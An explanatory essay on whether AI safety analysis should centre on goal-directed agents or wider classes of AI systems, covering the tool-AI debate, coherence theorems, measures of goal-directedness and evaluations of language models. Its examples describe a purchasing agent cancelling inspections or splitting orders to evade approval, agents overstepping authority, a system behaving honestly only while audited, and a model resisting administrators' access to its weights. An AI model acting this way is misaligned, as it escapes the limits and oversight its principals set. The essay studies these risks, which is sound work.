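# Should AI safety analysis focus on goal-directed agents or on a broader class of AI systems?

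## What is the disagreement about, and how did it arise?

AI safety is the study of how AI systems could cause serious harm and how to prevent it. Much of its theory concerns goal-directed agents, which are systems whose actions are best explained by their pursuit of certain outcomes, and which would act differently if other actions led to those outcomes. Critics of this narrow focus point out that most AI software does not work this way. They favour a broad focus that includes every system that steers the world towards some state, or every system that performs a task with AI. The disagreement dates back to at least 2012 and affects which systems researchers test and regulators cover.

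### One task, three designs

Suppose a company's purchasing department first buys a forecasting tool. The tool estimates how much steel and packaging the company will need next quarter and what suppliers will charge. A human buyer reads the estimates and places the orders. A risk analyst would check how accurate the forecasts are, especially in conditions absent from the historical data, such as a port strike. The analyst would also check whether the buyer still reviews the forecasts critically, because a buyer who has stopped doing so will place orders based on any errors in them. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* includes automation bias, the tendency to trust AI outputs without enough scrutiny, among the risks it covers.

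Now suppose the company splits the job among separate AI services. One forecasts demand, another finds suppliers, a third ranks their bids and a fourth drafts contracts. Each has a bounded task and no information about the rest. Every service may pass its own tests while the system as a whole produces a bad result. If the search service favours suppliers that answer quickly and the ranking service favours the cheapest, the company can become dependent on one large vendor, though nobody chose this and no service had it as a goal. So the analyst has to examine the connections between the services. The analyst also has to consider who else uses them, because if fifty competitors rent the same forecasting service, they may all try to buy the same steel in the same week.

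In the third design, the company gives an AI agent access to email, the ordering system and the bank account, and tells it to cut costs by 15 per cent. Accuracy still matters, but the main worry is now how the agent might reach that target. It could cancel quality inspections, or split a large order into small ones that each fall below the limit for managerial approval. Blocking one of these routes may only lead the agent to take another, so the analyst would block some deliberately to see what the agent does. *The Missing Boundary* (2026) found in its experiments that agents overstepped their authority even when their tasks were legitimate and solvable. It argues that controlling such agents means preserving the prohibitions on how they may work as carefully as the objective.

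All three designs could contain the same model. In current AI, a model is a large network of simple processing units joined by connections, whose strengths are called weights. Developers choose a training objective, which is a numerical measure of success such as how closely the model's predictions match real text, and an algorithm repeatedly adjusts the weights to improve the score. In reinforcement learning, the model tries out actions, and training makes the ones that earn a higher reward more likely. A company then builds a scaffold around the finished model, which is ordinary code that calls the model repeatedly, gives it tools and memory, and acts on its outputs. The company can make the model that wrote forecasts place orders by changing only the scaffold.

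None of this settles whether the system has a goal, meaning an outcome that it steers towards as circumstances change. The training objective describes how developers produced the model. A model that scored well may have ended up pursuing the score, something that correlated with the score during training, or nothing at all. A system is misaligned if it steers towards outcomes that its developers or users did not intend, as when a purchasing agent cancels inspections to reach its target. A forecasting tool that underestimates the demand for steel is inaccurate but not misaligned.

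The word "agent" is confusing here because it refers to both a product and a theoretical class. A deployed AI agent is a product in which a model works in a loop with tools and takes actions. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives examples including ChatGPT Agent and Claude Code. Such products are now common. According to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*, their safety depends on the prompts, tools and environment around the model as well as on the model itself. The same model is often more likely to comply with a harmful request when it runs as an agent than as a chatbot.

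A deployed agent is not necessarily goal-directed. A product that reorders paper whenever stock falls below a hundred boxes can run unsupervised for years, but it follows a rule and would keep ordering from a supplier that never delivered. Conversely, an advice program with no power to act might be goal-directed if it selects its answers for what they will lead the reader to do.

### Three nested classes

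Alex Flint's 2020 essay *The ground of optimization* describes three nested classes of system. The widest is AI services, Eric Drexler's term in *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019) for AI systems viewed as ways to deliver bounded results for a task with bounded resources and time. The next is optimising systems, which are physical systems that tend to move from many starting states to a small set of target states despite disturbances. The smallest is goal-directed agents.

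Flint gave an example for each. A network that identifies faces in photographs is an AI system but not an optimising system, because nothing corrects its answer if someone corrupts the computation halfway through. A tree is an optimising system because it still grows towards full size if someone cuts off a branch, or even fells it at the base of the trunk. It is not an agent, because no part of the tree optimises the rest. A robot with the goal of moving a ball to a particular spot is a goal-directed agent. If a barrier is in the way, a good enough robot will carry the ball over it.

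The classes nest only for artificial systems, since a tree is an optimising system but not an AI service. A better example of an optimising system here is another of Flint's, a short program that finds the square root of two by repeated small corrections. The program still arrives at the same answer if someone overwrites its current estimate while it runs, but few people would call it an agent.

The classes also contain different kinds of things. Drexler's services are products, while Flint's optimising systems are whole physical arrangements, such as the robot and ball together. The chain of purchasing services might therefore contain no agent but still form an optimising system together with the staff who adjust it every month to reduce spending.

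### From tool AI to optimising systems, 2012–2020

The dispute took its modern shape in May 2012. Holden Karnofsky, co-executive director of the charity evaluator GiveWell, had received repeated requests to assess the Singularity Institute, a charity that worked on "Friendly AI", meaning a very powerful AI built around a utility function (a numerical ranking of outcomes) that would be safe to maximise. Karnofsky declined to recommend the institute and explained why in *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)* (2012). He put the chance of a disastrous outcome above 90 per cent even if a hundred of the world's best-qualified people had checked such a design and found no fault in it, because complex plans usually fail without feedback along the way.

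Karnofsky thought a safer design was already in everyday use. Google Maps considers many routes, scores each one and displays the best, which the driver is free to ignore. It has no reason to deceive anyone. Karnofsky generalised this into two steps. The program first calculates which action A would maximise some parameter P, given a fixed set of data D. An agent then executes A, whereas a tool shows the user A, its likely consequences and the alternatives. Programmers can choose the tool version wherever they can separate the calculation from what follows it. Because nearly all existing software allows this, Karnofsky held that "tool AI" should be the default picture of advanced AI.

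Karnofsky objected that the institute seemed to assume agency without arguing for it. In a passage that a reader reposted for discussion as *Holden Karnofsky's Singularity Institute Objection 2*, he wrote that supporters had often referred him to a 2008 paper by Steve Omohundro for the claim that advanced AI would have certain goals. But the paper defined an artificial intelligence as a system that "has goals which it tries to accomplish by acting in the world", so the disputed premise was already part of the definition.

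Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the institute, answered the same year in *Reply to Holden on 'Tool AI'*. His main argument was that showing a plan to a user is much harder than it sounds. A chess computer's full explanation of why a move is best is a search tree of billions of positions, so the program needs a criterion for choosing what to tell the user. Yudkowsky borrowed a case from a commenter to show how a criterion could go wrong. A patient asks for the cheapest way to be rid of a disease, and the system replies that the patient will certainly die soon. The patient commits suicide in despair, which makes the prediction true and ends the disease at no cost. This could happen if the system selects explanations for their accuracy. If it selects them for the goodness of the result instead, it might tell the user a falsehood because that leads to the result.

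Yudkowsky also denied that software naturally works by giving advice. Computers reallocate memory and cars adjust their fuel mix without asking anyone, and trading programs place orders in microseconds, because getting human approval is usually not worth the time and effort. He replied to the charge that the institute had neglected tool AI by pointing out that AI pioneers such as John McCarthy and Marvin Minsky had not thought of it either, so it could hardly be the obvious solution. He also argued that a tool that planned better than people would need much the same machinery as an agent, such as a model of the world that includes the user, so the institute's research would apply to both.

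The suicide case is a weaker objection to Karnofsky's proposed scheme than it looks. Katja Grace drew the relevant distinction in the reading-group notes *Superintelligence 16*. A program can search for a plan that would produce many paperclips if the user carried it out, or for a sentence that would produce many paperclips once the user heard it. Only the search over sentences favours manipulation. The search over plans can still find one with a terrible side effect that the user fails to notice, but it does not reward hiding that effect. Yudkowsky's remarks about memory and fuel have held up better. They give a reason to expect that people will build agents as well as tools, though they do not show that tools are unsafe. The spread of deployed agents since then supports that expectation.

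The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave the discussion its standard vocabulary in the book *Superintelligence* (2014). An oracle answers questions. A genie carries out a command and then waits for the next. A sovereign acts on its own under an open-ended mandate. A tool is a system that its designers did not intend to be goal-directed. The first three terms were already in use at Bostrom's Future of Humanity Institute in Oxford, where *Risks and mitigation strategies for Oracle AI* had used them to examine whether a machine that only answers questions would be safe. *Superintelligence 15*, Grace's notes on Bostrom's chapter about these types, points out that oracles, genies and sovereigns could more or less imitate one another, so they differ more in how people might keep control of them than in what they could ultimately do. An oracle, for instance, can operate inside a sealed system with only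 a text channel to the outside.

Bostrom doubted that tool AIs would remain tools. He argued that ordinary programs are harmless because the searches they run are weak. A search strong enough to replace a superintelligent agent might return a plan that met the stated criterion in a disastrous way, or might start to plan its own work, for example by acquiring more computers. If agent-like behaviour is liable to appear by accident, it may be better to build an agent on purpose, with values that people can locate and inspect. Grace replied that Bostrom seemed to assume that a powerful tool would be a search process. A program that describes the consequences of a user's plan does choose one answer from a vast number, but it chooses for accuracy, not for the answer's effect on the world.

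In 2019 Drexler described agents as one class of product that a growing collection of AI services could supply, and denied that progress in AI depended on them. He still thought AI could be dangerous, and titled one chapter "The AI-services model brings ample risks". The same year Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, complained that writing on AI risk rested on the seldom-stated assumption that a superintelligent system must be maximising some utility function over the long term. Shah had made this assumption himself, and had begun in the field by working on how to give an AI the right utility function. He now argued that the theory of rational choice does not imply that an intelligent system must have goals. Still, he thought it quite likely that economic efficiency would make advanced systems goal-directed by default, and he wanted researchers to look for alternatives that could compete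 with them.

In a 2020 essay, Flint took up Drexler's point that agents are a tiny fraction of the possible intelligent systems, but he singled out optimising systems for special study "due to their potential to reshape the world".

### Danger, prevalence and method

Much of the disagreement comes from treating three questions as one: which systems are most dangerous, which ones people will build, and which ones an analyst can usefully study.

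Karnofsky claims that tools are safer than agents. The observation that most AI software is not an agent does little to answer the claim that agents are the main threat, because a less common kind of system can still be more dangerous. But a ranking by danger depends on which harms count. The categories in *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) include misuse, misalignment and structural risk, which is harm that arises from interactions among many actors and systems. On this analysis, people can lose control through disruption alone, without any AI gaining it. Fifty companies that use the same forecasting service might then deserve attention before a single cost-cutting agent does.

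What people will build depends on money and rivalry as much as on safety. Karnofsky responded in *Objection 2* to the argument that developers would choose agents to outrun their competitors. He said this called for security measures against reckless developers, who would be unlikely to slow down for a theory of Friendliness anyway. Predicting that agents will win in the market is different from arguing that they should, and Drexler made this distinction in his own work by labelling some parts of the services model as description and others as prescription.

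The remaining question is about method. Theorists like agents partly because knowing a system's goal helps them predict what it will do in situations nobody has tested. It is hard to see what could support similar predictions for all AI services, which include both face recognisers and trading programs. But a tidy theory of agents is not evidence that the dangerous systems are agents. The theory can also be useful for systems that fit it badly. An analyst who doubts that the purchasing product is goal-directed may still find it useful to treat it that way, if doing so predicts which route it will take when the first one closes.

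## What makes a system a goal-directed agent?

An analyst who treats the purchasing product as goal-directed needs to know what that description adds to a record of the product's past behaviour. AI safety researchers first borrowed an answer from economics, the expected-utility maximiser, an idealised decision maker that assigns a number, or utility, to each outcome and picks the action with the highest probability-weighted average. Suppose a reliable supplier is worth 70 to it for certain, while a cheap one is worth 100 if it delivers and nothing if it fails. The maximiser chooses the cheap supplier if it fails 20 per cent of the time, because the average is then 80, but chooses the reliable one if the cheap supplier fails 40 per cent of the time, which lowers the average to 60.

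### Must a capable system be coherent?

Hardly any software works this way internally. Coherence arguments are meant to show that a sufficiently capable system will still behave as though it did. Suppose an agent prefers apples to bananas, bananas to cherries and cherries to apples, and will pay a penny for each swap it likes. A seller can trade it a cherry for its apple, a banana for the cherry and an apple for the banana. The agent then has an apple again but three pennies fewer, and the seller can repeat the cycle. Philosophers call this a money pump. The agent has followed a dominated strategy, meaning another strategy would have left it better off in one respect it cares about and worse off in none. On this argument, a very capable agent would presumably avoid such losses, so its choices must look like those of an expected-utility maximiser. Writers on AI risk have often gone further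 and inferred that such a system would pursue goals, gather resources and resist shutdown.

In the 1940s, John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved that an agent's preferences fit the model if and only if they satisfy four axioms. Completeness requires that for any two options, the agent prefers one or is indifferent between them. Transitivity rules out circular preferences like the one with the fruit. Independence requires that an agent who prefers X to Y also prefers a gamble between X and Z to the same gamble with Y in place of X. Continuity requires that if the agent ranks Y between X and Z, some gamble between X and Z is better than Y and another is worse.

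Rohin Shah pointed out in *Coherence arguments do not entail goal-directed behavior* (2018) that the conclusion that a system maximises some utility function has very little content. For any policy, meaning a complete specification of what a system does after every possible history, we can define a utility function that gives 1 whenever the system does what the policy prescribes and 0 otherwise. The policy earns the maximum at every step, so it maximises that function. A robot that only twitches therefore maximises a utility function, and so does a program that always picks the action whose name begins with A. Neither pursues anything, and there is no obvious way to exploit either. Someone who knows only that a system maximises some utility function therefore can't predict anything about it.

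Shah argued that anyone who expects goal-directed AI has to base the case on what people will build and how they will train it, though he did not expect anyone to build a twitching superintelligence. He also accepted that a system with an explicitly programmed utility function would usually be goal-directed, because a function that someone can write down has to be fairly simple.

In *There are no coherence theorems* (2023), the philosopher Elliott Thornley disputed an earlier step in the argument. AI safety writers often cite "coherence theorems" as showing that any agent that does not fit the expected-utility model is liable to follow dominated strategies. Thornley examined the theorems they cite and found that none has this conclusion. Von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem is not about dominated strategies. Dutch book arguments concern guaranteed losses from a set of bets, but they constrain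 only an agent's beliefs, not its preferences. The complete class theorem covers both dominated strategies and preferences, but it assumes that the preferences are complete and transitive.

Thornley thinks completeness is the weak point, because an agent can have what he calls a preferential gap. Suppose someone cannot choose between a Fabergé egg and a long-lost wedding album. If they were indifferent, adding a dollar to the egg would make them prefer it, so if it doesn't, they have a gap. They might turn down the egg and the dollar for the album, then swap the album for the egg alone, and so lose a dollar. But their preferences don't force the second swap. They can avoid all such losses by never choosing something they like less than an option they have already turned down, and this rule never requires them to act against a preference.

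A critic objected in the essay's comments that one could equally say there are no voting impossibility theorems, because nobody has proved that the assumptions of Arrow's theorem always hold. Thornley replied that he had taken his definition of a coherence theorem from the writers he was criticising. A later post, *Let's look for coherence theorems*, stated the disputed claim more precisely and proved it false in general.

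Defenders have a better answer to Shah than to Thornley. Shah's construction works because it lets utility attach to actions. *A Simple Toy Coherence Theorem* (2024) attaches value only to the state of the world at some final time. Imagine a robot that can move between any of three rooms at each step and always stays where it is. If it starts in the kitchen, staying is the best policy only if no other room is worth more at the end. The same is true if it starts in the hall or the study, so all three rooms must be worth the same. But then every policy is equally good, and the goal doesn't explain why the robot stays put. When only distant outcomes have value, some behaviour fits no goal except one that values all outcomes equally, so the claim that a system maximises utility is no longer trivial.

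The theorem leaves out uncertainty, and a reader objected that it assumes what is in dispute, that the system chooses for the sake of outcomes. The robot also fits Thornley's account fairly well, since it loses nothing by staying put and one could describe it as having preferential gaps between all three rooms.

The defenders need a reason to expect that advanced AI will care about distant outcomes, and they usually point to training. Yudkowsky has replied to Shah that almost any environment that grades a system on later results will penalise behaviour that goes round in circles. Another participant imagined a class of teenagers with a pretend stock market who ignore easy profits because they would rather make the prices show funny numbers. Someone else answered that these pupils would soon run out of money and leave the market to those who cared about profit. In AI Impacts' *Coherence arguments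 imply a force for goal-directed behavior* (2021), Katja Grace accepted that coherence does not logically require goals but held that it creates some pressure towards them. That is a reasonable reading of the exchange. The strength of the pressure depends on what developers reward, which no theorem about rational choice can determine.

### Goals as good predictions

The philosopher Daniel Dennett argued that we are justified in attributing beliefs and goals to a system when doing so helps us predict what it will do. He called this way of predicting behavior the intentional stance. We could in principle predict a chess program's next move by tracing the currents in its chip or by reading its code, but it is far quicker to ask what a player who wanted to win would do.

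Richard Ngo, an AI safety researcher, objected in 2020 that this works only when we already know roughly which goals to expect. We know this for chess programs and other people, but not for a neural network with a trillion weights. A system may also pursue a goal without taking the best steps towards it, so Ngo wanted a definition based on the process behind the behaviour. He listed six traits, each a matter of degree. A goal-directed system understands that it is part of the world and affects it. It considers long sequences of actions, chooses among them by their outcomes, and is sensitive to effects that are distant in space or time. It works as a unified whole to carry out one plan, and it revises the plan when circumstances change.

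A calculator probably has none of these traits. A satellite navigation system has the third to a small degree, since it reroutes drivers around congestion. Ngo's list gives no way to combine the traits into one score, so two analysts could rate the same product quite differently. But it does show that a system can have some of the traits without the others, and that a high score doesn't necessarily mean a system is dangerous, since one with all six might have the goal of staying under human control.

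Laurent Orseau and colleagues had meanwhile turned Dennett's idea into a calculation in *Agents and Devices* (2018). They compared two kinds of explanation for the same behaviour. An agent explanation names a function that the system is optimising, while a device explanation simply maps inputs to outputs. Bayes' rule gives the odds between them:

P(agent | behaviour) / P(device | behaviour) = [P(agent) / P(device)] × [P(behaviour | agent) / P(behaviour | device)]

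According to *Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024), the method gives some prior weight to every goal it can describe, gives more to simpler goals, and allows for an agent that sometimes acts at random. This partly answers Ngo's first objection, because the observer no longer has to guess the goal in advance.

Suppose a mouse turns towards the cheese in all ten trials. An agent that wants cheese and errs 5 per cent of the time would do this about 60 per cent of the time. A device that flips a coin would do it once in 1,024 attempts on average, so the evidence favours the agent by roughly 600 to one. But a device with the rule "turn towards the smell" would explain the results at least as well as the agent. Choosing between these two explanations then depends mostly on their prior probabilities, unless someone tests the mouse in a new situation, such as a maze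 where the way to the cheese leads away from the smell at first.

*Discovering Agents* (Kenton et al., 2022) uses that kind of change to define agents, which are roughly the systems that would adapt their policy if their actions influenced the world in a different way. An experimenter could test the mouse by rigging the floor so that each step to the left carries it to the right. If the mouse learns to step the other way, its movements are decisions and the cheese is a goal, but not if it keeps stepping towards the smell and ends up further from the cheese.

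MacDermott and colleagues point out that the test gives only a yes or no answer and requires someone to label by hand which variables describe events and which describe the mechanisms behind them. The result also depends on how long the system has to adapt. A trained network with fixed weights may fail if tested immediately, even though its developers would have produced a different network if they had trained it in the altered world. So the analyst has to decide whether the training process is part of the system.

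### A number for goal-directedness

MacDermott and colleagues proposed a measure that comes in degrees, maximum-entropy goal-directedness (MEG). It scores how well the hypothesis that a system is optimising a given utility function predicts what the system does. The analyst first picks a candidate goal. For each level of success that is possible, the method then constructs the most random policy that achieves exactly that level. This yields a range of imaginary agents, from hopeless to perfect, that share the goal and have no other regularities. The score is the predictive accuracy of the best of them, minus the accuracy of a uniform guess:

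MEG(π) = max over q of E[ Σ ( ln q(d | s) − ln(1/n) ) ]

The formula averages over π, the system's actual policy, and q is one of the imaginary agents. The sum runs over the system's decisions. For each one, d is the option the system takes, s is what it observes, and n is the number of options.

Suppose a system chooses once between two actions, one of which brings a reward, and picks the rewarded action 90 per cent of the time. The imaginary agent that predicts it best also picks that action 90 per cent of the time. The average log-probability of that agent's predictions is 0.9 × ln 0.9 + 0.1 × ln 0.1, or −0.325, compared with ln 0.5, or −0.693, for a uniform guess. The system's score is the difference, about 0.37 nats (the unit of information for natural logarithms). A coin-flipper scores 0, because no imaginary agent predicts it better than a uniform guess. A system that always picks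 the reward scores 0.69, the maximum for a choice between two actions. The paper's example, a mouse that goes towards the cheese 80 per cent of the time, scores 0.19.

The measure gives consistent failure the same score as consistent success. A system that picks the unrewarded action 90 per cent of the time also scores 0.37, since failure that consistent is no more likely to be an accident than equally consistent success. MacDermott and colleagues note that one could make the score negative when a system performs worse than chance, but they kept the simpler version. They also proved that a system scores 0 for any outcome it cannot affect.

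They tried the measure on a small grid where the player must reach a goal square without stepping off a cliff, while wind sometimes pushes it a square too far. As they made the player's moves more random, its score fell towards zero. A low score can also mean that the task was easy. When they enlarged the goal from one square to a block of up to four by four, even a perfect player scored lower, because more policies would have done well.

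Shah's twitching robot shows why it matters which variables the analyst measures. Any system that behaves deterministically gets the maximum score if the candidate goal is its own actions. The analyst can avoid this only by choosing a target outside the system, such as a position on the grid. For the same reason, MacDermott and colleagues say it would not be very insightful to score a language model against the text it writes. The score may also be misleadingly low if the analyst doesn't test for the outcome the system is really steering towards.

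Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, conclude from difficulties like these that nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively. The mouse might want this cheese, any cheese, or an end to its hunger, and it is unclear whether it would still count as wanting cheese if it went for cheese only when there were olives too. Each answer gives a different goal to test for and may give a different score. Measurement is harder still with two mice that watch each other and might be bluffing, because a model of one has to contain a model of the other, and the computation grows exponentially with the number of possible decisions. In Rajcic and Søgaard's view, a score indicates only how well a formal model fits the system.

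This is a serious objection to any attempt to identify a single goal for a system, but it matters less to an analyst who already has a particular outcome in mind. Rajcic and Søgaard compare the mouse to a language model that tries to stop administrators from accessing its weights. An analyst can specify that outcome exactly and test how well it predicts the model's actions, even if there is no single answer to what the model wants.

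### Looking inside

All of these measures except Ngo's list can be applied without looking inside the system, whereas structural definitions depend on how it works internally. Evan Hubinger and colleagues proposed in 2019 that a system is an optimiser if it internally searches through possible outputs, plans or strategies for ones that score well on an objective explicitly represented within it. This definition excludes twitching robots, however one describes their behaviour.

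The main argument for examining a system's internals is that two systems with different goals can behave identically. A purchasing agent that cares about honest accounts and one that cares only about passing audits will both keep honest accounts while auditors are watching. Knowledge of a system's structure might also remain more reliable when conditions change, because a goal that predicts behaviour in familiar conditions may only be correlated with the system's actual goal. MacDermott and colleagues concede both points, but judged in 2024 that reverse-engineering neural networks was still at an early stage and that behavioural methods were more tractable.

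Hubinger's definition also faces a difficulty in principle. Ngo asked what, if anything, a human brain represents explicitly. If it represents nothing explicitly, the definition excludes humans, the clearest case we have of a goal-directed system. Some researchers have sidestepped the question by training a classifier to tell apart networks trained on sparse and dense rewards by their internal activity, treating sparse rewards as a sign of goal-directedness. As Rajcic and Søgaard observe, this method builds in whatever idea of a goal was used to choose the examples.

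### Measurements on language models

How do these ideas fare with the models that companies now deploy? Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, began from the observation that failure can have two causes. A model that builds a poor tower of blocks may be unable to measure the blocks, or it may not have bothered. They defined goal-directedness as a model's propensity to use its resources and capabilities to achieve a given goal, and computed it as

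GD = (actual performance − random performance) / (performance with full use of abilities − random performance)

Suppose random towers average 15 centimetres, and a model making full use of its abilities would average 18. If the model's towers average 17, it scores two-thirds. A clumsy model can still score 1 if it does as well as its abilities allow.

It is difficult to find out what full use would look like. Everitt and colleagues chose tasks that divide into parts, tested each model on the parts separately, and simulated how well it would do on the whole task if it performed each part as well as it had separately. In one task, a model had to build the tallest possible tower from two blocks. Each block was between 5 and 10 centimetres high. The model could measure the blocks as often as it liked, but each measurement had a random error of about 10 per cent. In another task, it had to divide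 the blocks into two towers of nearly equal height. A third added the actual building, with a 20 per cent chance that any action would go wrong and a 20 per cent chance of a distracting Wikipedia passage. The fourth combined all of these. Eight models from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic attempted each task with three, four and five blocks, 30 times per setting.

Most of the eight models did not make full use of their abilities. All eight took significantly fewer measurements when finding the height of a block was a step in a larger task than when it was the whole task. Gemini 1.5 Pro measured each of five blocks once, wrote that it should probably take more measurements, and then built a poor tower without taking them. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash came closest to the maximum score. The models ranked in roughly the same order on all four tasks, which suggests that the measure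 captures a fairly stable property. Telling Gemini 2.0 Flash to "really go for it" helped, but the model still did not make full use of its abilities.

These models date from early 2025 or before, so their scores are no guide to current models. A more important limit for safety is that the design measures only how fully a model pursues the goal in the prompt, while safety researchers worry most about goals that nobody put there. As Everitt and colleagues acknowledge, a low score could mean that a model makes little effort or that it has another aim, such as finishing quickly because its training rewarded short answers.

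*A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (Arghal, Chen and colleagues, 2026) examines both the behaviour and the internal representations of GPT-OSS-20B, an open-weight model from OpenAI. The model navigated grids ranging from 7 × 7 to 15 × 15 squares, with the whole grid visible as text. It made more mistakes on larger and more maze-like grids. It performed equally well when the experimenters rotated or reflected a grid, or swapped the start and the goal, as one would expect if the goal was guiding its moves. When a locked door blocked the route, the model fetched the key and reached the goal in every run.

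Then the experimenters removed the door and left the key, which now had no use. The model still picked it up in 17 per cent of runs, and 75 per cent of its mistaken moves went towards the key. On grids with two equally short routes, one of which had a useless key on it, the model collected the key 67 per cent of the time. It reached the goal 71 per cent of the time on these grids, compared with 76 per cent on identical grids without a key. Arghal and colleagues suspect that the model had learned to associate keys with progress in games. If so, explaining its behaviour requires both the goal in the prompt and a conflicting habit from training.

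Arghal and colleagues trained a second, small network, known as a probe, to reconstruct the grid from the model's internal activity. It identified about 70 per cent of the squares correctly and usually placed the player and the goal within two squares of their true positions. On average, 82.5 per cent of the model's moves made sense on the reconstructed grid. Of the moves that were wrong on the real grid, 58 per cent were right on the reconstructed one. They take this as a sign that many of the mistakes came from an inaccurate internal representation of the grid rather than a failure to pursue the goal.

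That interpretation is attractive but uncertain. The model has only four possible moves, so some wrong moves will look right on an inaccurate map by chance. In most conditions, the real grid also predicted the model's moves better than the reconstruction did. The reconstruction did better when Arghal and colleagues allowed for several possible positions of the player and the goal, but this also made the test easier to pass.

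The researchers used another probe to look for the model's plan. After the model had reasoned about the grid, the probe predicted its next move correctly 66 per cent of the time, compared with 25 per cent by chance. It predicted the next five moves correctly at most 7 per cent of the time, which is far above the 0.1 per cent expected by chance but still weak evidence of a plan. When the researchers altered the model's internal activity to change where it represented the player or the goal, its choices changed only if they altered every layer at once. They found information about the goal inside the model but did not show which part of the model drives its behaviour.

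### A thermostat, a chess engine and a model in a scaffold

Behavioural and structural definitions classify even a thermostat differently. We can predict its behaviour almost perfectly by assuming it is trying to keep the room at 20 degrees. It would get the top score for that target on MacDermott and colleagues' measure, since it never makes the wrong choice between on and off. Orseau's comparison would probably favour the device explanation, because "switch on below 20" is at least as short as any description of a goal. The thermostat would fail Kenton's test, because if an electrician rewired the heater to cool the room, it would still switch the heater on as the temperature dropped. It also does no internal search. It therefore counts as goal-directed only under a definition for which good prediction in normal conditions is enough.

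A traditional chess engine is the clearest case for the structural side. It searches millions of positions for a move that scores well on a function that a programmer can point to. It also behaves like a goal-directed system, since it finds another way to win when the opponent blocks the first. Yet its goal concerns only the game. The engine has no representation of the computer it runs on, so it can't plan to stop anyone from switching it off. On Ngo's list, it rates well on planning and flexibility but very badly on self-awareness and scale. People told only that a chess engine is goal-directed may overestimate its danger or conclude that goals in general are harmless.

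The language model in a scaffold is harder to classify, partly because it is unclear whether to classify the model alone or the model and scaffold together. Suppose the purchasing agent sends an order and the supplier refuses it. A single call to the model produces some text and ends. But the scaffold calls the model again with a prompt that includes the refusal and the 15 per cent target, and the model suggests another supplier. The combination changes its actions when the old ones stop working, which is what Kenton's test looks for. The model might not persist at all without the loop. No one can yet identify a search or an objective inside the model as confidently as a chess programmer can in a chess program, though results like Arghal's suggest that the model does hold some information about where it is going. It is safest to say that the combined system behaves as a goal-directed agent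 over a certain range of obstacles. Experiments are needed to find out how far that range extends and whether the target in the prompt is the only thing directing the model.

### Which disagreements are about words?

Some of the dispute over whether to focus on agents or on a broader class of systems disappears once people say which definition of "agent" they are using. If every expected-utility maximiser is an agent and every system maximises something, then a focus on agents includes every system. Nobody defends that position, but people adopt it unintentionally whenever they prove a result about maximisers in general and apply it to systems that pursue distant outcomes.

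The boundary between agents and Flint's optimising systems also depends on the definition of an agent. A thermostat heating a room counts as an agent under a purely predictive definition, as do many of the systems that critics accuse agent theorists of ignoring, but none of these count under a structural definition. Two analysts could therefore agree on which systems are dangerous and still disagree about whether those systems are agents.

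Google Maps, Karnofsky's example of a tool, satisfies Hubinger's definition of an optimiser because it searches for the best-scoring route, even though it only gives advice. Karnofsky and his critics could agree on this and still disagree about whether to call it a tool or an agent. Their main disagreement was over whether a much more powerful search would remain as harmless, which can't be settled by choosing a definition.

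People may also disagree about whether a system is an agent because they are examining different parts of it. In a purchasing department that uses an AI model, someone who examines only the model may find no lasting goal. Someone who also examines the scaffold and the staff who keep adjusting the model and scaffold may find a system that pursues lower costs very effectively. One of them may then call for research on agents and the other for research on services, even though both are worried about the same department.

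Other disagreements do not depend on how "goal-directed agent" is defined. Shah and Yudkowsky could adopt the same definition and still differ over how strongly training pushes systems towards long-range goals. And if the fifty companies with a shared forecasting service cause a steel shortage, neither the companies nor the service was pursuing that outcome. An analyst who studies only goal-directed agents will miss the shortage under every definition proposed so far.

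## What is an optimising system, and does the danger lie there?

Alex Flint defines an optimising system as one that tends to move from anywhere in a basin of attraction to a smaller target set inside it, even if something disturbs it along the way. Both sets lie within the configuration space, which contains every state the system could be in. The definition covers agents and also physical systems that repeatedly reach the same result even though nothing in them is pursuing it.

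An optimising system has to include both whatever does the steering and whatever is steered. In *The ground of optimization*, Flint imagines a sealed chamber containing builders, materials, food and a blueprint. If someone removes some walls, the builders replace them and still finish the house. A table of moving billiard balls is not an optimising system, because moving one ball changes where they come to rest. A satellite isn't one either, because it stays in its new orbit if something knocks it out of the old one. Flint describes an existential catastrophe as the point at which life on Earth, viewed as one optimising system, passes the edge of its basin.

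### A worked example

Flint's program for finding the square root of two shows how the parts of the definition fit together. The program tries to make (x² − 2)² as small as possible. This quantity is never negative, and it is zero when x² is exactly 2. At each step the program calculates the slope, 4x(x² − 2), and moves x a short way downhill. With a step size of 0.05, the rule is:

new x = x − 0.05 × 4x(x² − 2)

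If x starts at 1, the slope is −4, so the next estimate is 1.2, followed by 1.334 and 1.393. Suppose someone overwrites 1.393 with 2. The slope there is 16, so the program subtracts 0.8 and gets 1.2 again. It then repeats 1.334 and 1.393 and goes on to 1.410, 1.413 and 1.414. It reaches the right answer three steps later than it would have without the interference.

Flint wrote that the first estimate could be any number, which isn't quite right. If x starts at −1, the program finishes at −1.414, the other number whose square is 2. If x starts at 0, it stays there, because the slope is zero. A large enough disturbance also makes the program fail. With this step size, overwriting x with 3 sends it to −1.2 and from there to the negative root. Overwriting it with 4 makes the estimates swing further and further from zero. The program also has no protection against someone editing its code. A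 claim that a system will reach its target "despite disturbances" therefore means little unless it specifies which disturbances and how large.

### A ball, a tree and a robot

One of Flint's three measures for comparing optimising systems is robustness, which is how many kinds of disturbance a system can withstand, and how severe, while still moving towards its target. A ball in a valley will roll back to the bottom after a push, but not if someone puts a barrier in the way or carves the ball into a cube. A robot with the goal of getting the ball to the bottom can lift it over the barrier. But the robot adds weaknesses, because one cut wire or altered bit of memory might disable it, whereas hardly any change that small would stop a ball from rolling downhill. A tree can recover from worse damage than either, and Flint observed in 2020 that no machine could survive comparable dismemberment.

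Duality is how clearly the system divides into a part that optimises and a part that it acts on. The robot and the ball divide easily, but a tree doesn't divide at all. Its DNA can't be singled out as the controlling part, because every cell has its own copy and the DNA can do nothing without the rest of the cell. Daniel Filan, another AI safety researcher, had asked whether a person's liver is an optimiser for making money, since the person would earn nothing without it. Flint thought the question had no answer, just as there is no answer to whether a planet or its star is doing the orbiting.

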